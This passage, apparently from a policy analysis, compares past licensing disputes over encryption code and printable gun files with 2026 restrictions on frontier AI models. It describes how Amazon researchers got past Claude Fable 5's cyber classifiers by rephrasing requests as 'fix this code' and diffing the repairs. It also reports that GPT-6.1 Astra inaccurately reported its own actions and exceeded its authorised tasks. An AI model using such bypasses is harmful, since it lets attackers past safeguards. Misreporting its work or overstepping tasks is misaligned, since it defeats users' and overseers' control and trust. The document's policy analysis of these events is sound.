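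The table compares the licensing systems in these cases. The details of the gun-file system come from Jones's dissent.

| System | Deadline for officials | Grounds for refusal | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's film board before 1965 | None | Obscenity; tending to corrupt morals or incite crime | Only if the exhibitor appealed; the ban continued meanwhile |
| Commerce licences for encryption code in 1999 | 90 days; none after referral to the President | National security and foreign policy interests | None |
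| State Department licences for gun files in 2016 | 60 days, with many exceptions | World peace, national security, or "otherwise advisable" | None for refused licences |

On paper, the State Department's system looked at least as vulnerable under *Freedman* as the encryption rules. Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would let it publish while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that:

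- it was likely to win the case;
- it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm;
- this harm outweighed the harm to the government;
- an injunction would not damage the public interest.

The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, agreed by two votes to one. The majority accepted that losing free speech rights, even briefly, is irreparable harm. But the organisation's loss would be temporary if it had to wait a few years to publish and then won, whereas files it published in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever" even if it lost, so an injunction would in effect be permanent. The majority decided that the potential harm to the government was greater, and did not consider who was likely to win.

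A government could use this argument against almost any developer that wanted to publish weights during a lawsuit, because weights are just as hard to retrieve. The argument also reverses the burden that *Freedman* put on the censor. Defense Distributed had to sue and show why it should be allowed to publish, even though the State Department had not gone to court to prove that the files were dangerous. The company had already gone more than three years without publishing them. When the full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear *Defense Distributed v. United States* in 2017, the dissent objected that the panel had relied on a "mere assertion" of national security.

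The comparison of harms also treats the publisher's loss as temporary. That may be true of a gun design, which works as well after five years as it did at first. But a frontier model would be obsolete by then, so winning the case would gain the developer almost nothing.

### Old copies and new files

Defense Distributed argued that it was absurd to forbid it from posting files that anyone could download elsewhere. The Fifth Circuit majority answered that the injunction would also cover files it had not yet published, including instructions for making a metal part of an AR-15 rifle on a milling machine. Most of the potential harm had therefore not yet happened. The same distinction applies between K3's weights, which are already published, and those of its successors, which are not.

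The court could have let the organisation repost the old files while keeping the ban on the new ones. Reposting would have made the old files easier to find, but it would have added much less to what was available than publishing new files.

In June 2018 the State Department settled with Defense Distributed, and on 27 July it approved the files for release. New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action if the organisation did not stop offering them to the state's residents. Washington and other states sued the State Department, arguing that it had not followed the legally required procedure for such a change, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. Courts can therefore hear challenges from people who fear the consequences of publication, as well as from publishers facing a ban.

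By 31 July Defense Distributed had taken the files off its website. From August to November it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead, according to the Third Circuit. An order that covers only online posting can be fairly easy to get around. The same would be true for model weights, since a portable drive can hold most open-weight models.

In January 2020 the government issued rules that transferred most such files to the Commerce Department. The states got another injunction, but the Ninth Circuit reversed it and the transfer took effect in 2021. Defense Distributed had meanwhile added the State Department to a new lawsuit. In March 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), dismissed the organisation's request for an order against the department as moot, meaning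 there was no longer a live dispute to decide, because the department no longer controlled the files and the organisation had not sued Commerce. Defense Distributed argued that the State Department still controlled files for automatic weapons, but it had never asked for a ruling on any. The judge said its $5 million claim for breach of the settlement belonged in a different court unless it reduced the claim to $10,000.

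Almost ten years after the 2013 letter, no court had issued a final ruling on whether the State Department could lawfully demand the removal of the files. In both this case and *Bernstein*, the government changed its rules or the agency in charge before an appeals court could settle the main question. A developer who challenges a restriction on weights could find that the order has expired or been transferred to another department by the time a judge is ready to rule.

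Even after the change of agency, gun files posted online ready for use in a 3D printer or milling machine still need an export licence, because Commerce's exemption for published information does not cover them. The government could exclude weights in the same way, and the first developer to challenge that exclusion would have to argue that weights are more like the Snuffle encryption code than like printable gun files.

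New Jersey made it a crime to distribute printable gun files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed resumed publishing the files online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and refuses the files to people outside the United States and to New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence. The law has changed what the original publisher does, but it cannot remove the copies on other sites.

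Defense Distributed also challenged New Jersey's law, and that case led to the Third Circuit's test for code. The organisation lost because its complaint did not explain how anyone used the files for expression. The files ranged from plain text about gun laws to designs ready for a printer, and the organisation had declined the trial judge's offer to let it describe them in more detail. The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*).

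In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" without further proof that it is expressive. If the Court took the case and agreed with them, publishers of readable source code would no longer have to provide that proof. Developers of AI models would still have to show that weights communicate something to people.

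## Limiting access without a legal order: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and the federal review

Officials told both Daniel Bernstein and Defense Distributed that they needed a licence, so each had a decision to challenge in court. In 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to several hosted models, although no law or order required it. Both did so by choice, and OpenAI also did so once because the White House asked. The government then set up a voluntary review of new models before release. Limits imposed without a legal order are quick to introduce and lift, but people who don't get access may have no decision to challenge.

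| Model | Who decided | Published criteria | Who had access meanwhile | How long, and how it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | General: makers of critical software | About 50 organisations from April; about 150 more invited in June | 63 days, until Anthropic launched a similar model for general use |
| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices asked; OpenAI agreed | None | About 20 companies | 13 days, until the Commerce Department approved the launch |
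| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's own safety policy | Not the public | About four weeks, until OpenAI released it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A general standard with no stated pass mark | Not the public | OpenAI called off the launch |
| Models in the federal review | Developers volunteer; the head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify | None; the benchmark is classified | The government, then "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days for the government; no stated limit for the partner stage |

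### Anthropic's choice: Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to offer the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after this programme, lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

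Anthropic chose the partners itself. On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, explaining in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It had worked with the US government and others before expanding, and each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria would not help a smaller company argue that it should have been included, although Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools this powerful.

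By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla's result is the best evidence that the limited release made software safer, because it includes repairs as well as discoveries.

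Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. There the repairs lagged far behind the discoveries:

| Open-source flaws by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the projects | 530 |
| Reported flaws patched | 75 |

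The projects had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. If the unchecked flaws are serious as often as the checked ones, the model found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which only about 2% had been patched. Anthropic pointed out that the projects were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs and that its count probably missed some patches. But it acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

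In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that something about the data seemed fishy, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but outsiders therefore had to take its totals on trust. At first, its partners could not share their findings publicly because they had signed confidentiality agreements. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that Anthropic relaxed these terms in May.

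Another figure from the May update suggests that patching quickly did not always require access to the best model. Business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they did not have to report each flaw to a volunteer and wait.

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had not built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that an Anthropic manager described as deliberately conservative. Three days after that, the Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Fable 5. In late June OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing attack code. Project Glasswing therefore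 gave defenders a head start of roughly two to three months, less than the 6 to 12 months in which Anthropic had expected many other companies to catch up.

Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, including a later version of Mythos. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of these levels.

### OpenAI's choice: two delays of Astra

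In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's published safety policy, which the company had also used to assess gpt-oss. The policy required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company expanded its tests and introduced isolated test environments and closer monitoring. It also voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model was released on 3 September. OpenAI wrote the policy and ran the tests itself, but outsiders could compare its decision with the policy because it was public.

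OpenAI gave less information for comparison when it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The model wrote better than its predecessor and could do more complex work on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking with the user. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two areas. Jain did not give a pass mark. OpenAI called off the October launch, began investigating the cause of the behaviour, and hoped to build later GPT-6 models from the same base.

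Releasing the model only to selected customers would have made less sense for GPT-6.1 Astra than it did for Mythos Preview. Anthropic worried mainly about what malicious users would do with its model, so it could reduce the risk by choosing the users. But a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm even when the customer is trustworthy. Because OpenAI withheld the model from every customer, none could complain that a competitor had it.

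### The government's choice: GPT-5.6

In late June the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman had also spoken with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

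OpenAI released the three versions of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI publicly described a smaller government role in choosing customers than Altman described to his staff. In a memo obtained by The Information, he wrote that the government was "approving access customer by customer". The company's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". A company left out could not tell from these statements whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never put its name forward.

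It also could not find out what made a model "Mythos-like". OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below Critical. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Yet the model matched Mythos Preview on the attack-writing test while generating about a third as much text. Experts could reasonably disagree about which result mattered more, and the government had published no standard for deciding between them.

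OpenAI agreed to the limit because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks. But it objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

The limit lasted 13 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* reported that the Commerce Department approved a public launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests. OpenAI opened the preview to users worldwide on 7 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, and launched the models two days later. It had planned to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work, and outside testers kept trying to break those safeguards. There is much less public evidence of what the limited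 preview achieved than there is for Project Glasswing, where partners could count the flaws they had fixed.

In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the policy close to the worst possible because officials were making opaque decisions case by case. He thought the first few weeks of such a delay would do little harm, since companies have other preparations to finish before a launch, but that delays of months would erode the American lead over China. He also noted that OpenAI could keep developing its next model at the same pace while releases slowed, so the public would fall further behind what the company had internally.

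### The executive order of 2 June

The government had planned a more regular process. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but the signing fell through after last-minute phone calls, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

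The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

- A developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
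- The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long the partner stage lasts. If a developer gave its partners two weeks, 44 days could pass between the start of the government's access and the public launch.

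Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials can still restrict models using powers they have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models.

### The August framework

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House showed the final version to a larger group of companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they had to rely on memory. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

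Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people at the briefing. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and leaves out open-weight ones. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". While officials from several agencies review a model, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that these requirements would address a common gap in earlier proposals, which let companies use unreleased models internally without oversight.

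A month later, companies still had basic questions, including how to begin a review and who would see their models. One person told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean" (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The White House had not said who the trusted partners were or whether they could include foreign governments.

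Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the rest. Publishing the test questions could let developers train their models to do well or badly on them, and might show attackers which methods worry the NSA. But the government could publish who conducts the review, how a company applies and how it chooses trusted partners without revealing the questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only the companies know what it contains. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefing also had to decide whether to volunteer for a process they had not seen.

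People also disagree about how voluntary the review is. The order contains no penalty for staying out, but lawyers at the firm Skadden warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or selection as trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement "de facto licensing". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Chinese outlet Yicai that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company has no real room to refuse (*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 2026). The GPT-5.6 episode supports her view, since OpenAI disliked the government's terms but accepted them.

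### How someone left out could object

Private companies may generally choose their customers, so a court would need a specific reason, such as a breach of contract or competition law, to help a company that Anthropic had left out of Project Glasswing. The free speech argument from the encryption cases would not help, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not Anthropic. Exclusion can still put a company at a competitive disadvantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview, while many smaller competing security firms did not. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the choice of trusted partners in the federal review to have similar effects on competition.

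The government did make a request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, but a customer would have struggled to challenge it in court. Federal courts can review an agency's final action, which usually means a completed decision with legal consequences. The government could have argued that it had only made a request, which OpenAI was free to refuse.

The customer would also have had to show that the government caused the refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to suppress their posts. The US Supreme Court rejected their request for an injunction because they had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them further harm. Altman's memo would have been strong evidence of the government's role in choosing customers, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had described its cooperation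 as voluntary. Informal pressure can still be unlawful if the plaintiff proves coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court let the National Rifle Association pursue its claim that a New York regulator had coerced insurers into dropping it because of its views.

OpenAI was in the best position to do that, because it knew what officials had said and had lost sales. It also had the most to lose from a lawsuit, which could have lasted far longer than the limit and damaged its relations with the people who would review its next model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that without a common standard each company has to negotiate alone with the government.

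A developer that disagrees with the NSA director's decision under the executive order faces a further obstacle because the record is classified. The law firm WSGR Data Advisor concludes that developers have limited ability to challenge the decision. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer would have to base its case on some other law. A developer that declined the review would break no rule, which again would leave a court with little to examine.

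Researchers have trouble finding out what they have missed. RUSI reports that some security researchers with access don't understand what kind they have, and that nobody has agreed how much access an outside evaluator needs. Someone who doubted that GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like" would have needed access to both models to check. A researcher could request the government's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts properly classified information.

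Foreign governments depend on goodwill for access. Allies can get it, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos Preview, but they have no right to it. A government that is refused can complain through diplomats or invest in its own models and in open-weight ones, and RUSI expects many to make such investments. The EU is in a stronger position because its AI Act gives it a published legal basis for demanding access to a model.

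Members of Congress can ask questions that customers cannot. Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to ask the White House what standards it used to evaluate models. The sponsors of a House bill want to move such reviews to a civilian agency.

The main argument for informality is speed. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, whereas the Commerce Department's licensing rules for encryption allowed 90 days for the first decision alone. A company can also change an informal limit as it learns more. Anthropic loosened its partners' confidentiality terms within about a month and announced places for about 150 more organisations within two months. If officials had to give formal notice and hear appeals before every change, they might keep a limit longer than the risk required, or defend in court a mistake they would otherwise have quietly dropped.

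But GPT-5.6 came out quickly because officials were satisfied quickly. If they had wanted another two months, OpenAI could not have cited a deadline. A short public notice with a reason, an expiry date and a contact for objections need not have slowed the release. It need not have revealed anything sensitive either, since OpenAI published its own results on the model's hacking abilities the day the preview began.

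## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later.

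### The launch and the shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards before the launch. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and nobody objected.

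Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past the classifiers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to look into the finding, and the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could indeed be removed.

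At 1 p.m. on Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to the Anthropic source. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on a series of calls that the bypass was narrow, and asked for more time and information. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

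Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. It tells one company that it now needs an export licence, and it takes effect at once. This one also covered deemed exports, meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign countries. It would also have had to exclude foreign users in the United States and some of its own engineers. The R Street Institute points out that users sign up with an email address, do not state their nationality and can easily disguise their location, and that an American user could forward the model's answers to anyone.

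When Amodei told Lutnick that Anthropic could no longer keep the model available, Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The Wall Street Journal reported the exchange, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Around then, prediction markets gave the models about a 55% chance of returning by 1 July. Lutnick eased the restrictions in two further letters.

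| Date of letter | What it required | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | A licence before any foreign person received either model | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | No licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own; no change for Fable 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic | About 100 US organisations |
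| 30 June | No licence for either model, but Commerce may reimpose the requirement | Everyone, from 1 July | The same US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated to add others |

In the second letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The third letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

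Anthropic said that under the agreement it would give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. It had also trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocked the technique Amazon had found. The new classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which Anthropic passes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

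Lutnick could bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. No one has published the exact terms of the commitments, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping them. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes him as saying in September, "They've done what we asked".

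### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the government's case on X the day after the shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post, which said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's full hacking abilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the order when he declined. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious.

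Lutnick's first letter emphasized instead that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what evidence led him to think so.

Anthropic replied within hours in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and said that applying this standard to all developers would stop nearly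 all new releases.

The two sides also disagree about the phone calls. A White House official told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that officials had begged the company for hours to work with them. A person close to Anthropic said officials had not begged, but had set a deadline and given no details of the threat. A source close to the company also told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. In both accounts, officials wanted Fable taken down and Anthropic had not done it when the letter came. Mowshowitz thought the government's technical case was nonsense, but that Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued.

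Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, gives the best public description of Amazon's work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's paper. Amazon's researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote some new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but it wrote repairs when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

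Moussouris did not regard this as a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing are everyday work for defenders. She thought nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. But the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*. An attacker could therefore submit another organisation's code with the same request, compare the repaired version with the original, and learn where the weakness was.

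The disagreement therefore depends on whether Fable gave attackers more than they could get elsewhere. On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the US government had no power to switch off. About 100 security professionals had meanwhile made a similar argument about other models in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief.

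Officials could reply that a test on easy code shows only that the safeguard failed, and that a harder test might have revealed more of what Mythos can do. Mowshowitz proposes settling this with real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found an attack that weaker models missed. Researchers would test whether people using Fable with the "fix this code" technique did better on that software than people using GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. Nobody has published such a test. A government official told Fox Business that the bypass had opened up the stronger model's full abilities, but no evidence for this is public either.

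Anthropic's account is better supported by the public evidence, but nearly all of that evidence comes from the company or from a reviewer it chose. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. When a House committee asked in July who had assessed the risk, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler named the same centre. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and had not gone through a review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

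The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. If officials were also worried about who had access to Mythos, Anthropic could not have addressed that concern by testing Fable.

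### What the order could reach

Anthropic could obey the order in an evening because the models' weights had never left its servers (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic had said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, none of whom had to do anything for the shutdown to work. Keeping the weights on its servers also let the company start restoring access the day after the order ended.

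The shutdown did not affect answers that users had already received. In three days, they could have saved code, lists of software flaws, or material for distilling the model. Anthropic had some ability to detect this because it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days and could search it for misuse. If it found any, it could close the customer's account.

The order also did not restrict any other model. An attacker who wanted code "fixed" could use GPT-5.5, one of Anthropic's older models, or Kimi K2.7 on a private machine. An administration official told Axios that other models did not need controls because they were less capable than Mythos. That is a reason to restrict Mythos-level hacking, but the demonstration that prompted the order involved abilities those other models shared. In a follow-up post in July, Moussouris wrote that the cutoff had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who improve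 their models partly by distilling American ones, but had not slowed them down.

### The same letter after an open release

Suppose Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June and received the same letter three days later. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, but Llama 3 gives a starting point for how quickly people might have downloaded it. At that model's average of about 7,000 downloads an hour, there would have been roughly 500,000 in 72 hours. Fable would probably have been much larger and harder to run, so assume only 1% of that number, or 5,000 copies, each with a different holder. If each holder independently obeyed a request to delete the file with probability 0.999, the chance that no copy survived would be

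0.999^5000 ≈ 0.007,

which is less than 1%. On average, five copies would remain.

Even that assumes somebody could make the request. Lutnick's letter bound Anthropic, which would have had to take down its own page, but he would have needed separate orders for American websites and cloud companies. He had no authority over most holders abroad.

| Step in June 2026 | What happened with hosted models | What would have happened with published weights |
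|---|---|---|
| Cutting off access | Anthropic did it in under five hours | Anthropic's page would close, and existing copies would keep working |
| Looking for earlier misuse | Anthropic had 30 days of records | Anthropic would have no record of private use |
| Letting selected organisations back in | Anthropic reopened access for about 100 | Anyone with a copy would still have access |
| Repairing the safeguard | Anthropic added a classifier for every user | Users could run the model without the classifier |

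If Fable 5's weights had been published, the argument about the jailbreak would hardly have mattered, because anyone with the weights could have left out the classifiers and fine-tuned away the model's refusals. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so publishing Fable's weights would also have given skilled users something close to Mythos.

If the weights had been published, officials could still have pressed American cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would have made it much harder to use if it was as big as Kimi K3. But Lutnick would have had to act before 9 June to keep the weights from spreading. Officials had tested the safeguards by then and, by Anthropic's account, had raised no objection. They could still change their minds on the fourth day because the model was hosted and its weights had not been released.

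### Costs to customers and allies

Customers had no warning and no part in the negotiations. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day suspension falls between the short outages for which contracts usually provide credits and the long ones that may let a customer end the contract. It advises companies to cover government-ordered suspensions in their contracts and to have a substitute model ready. Security teams at the approved American Glasswing partners lost two weeks of searching for flaws, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners.

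Allied governments also lost access. The EU was offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for the UK but did not get one, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. The policy researcher Helen Toner said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that export control was poorly suited to the US government's aim, because allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence at the time.

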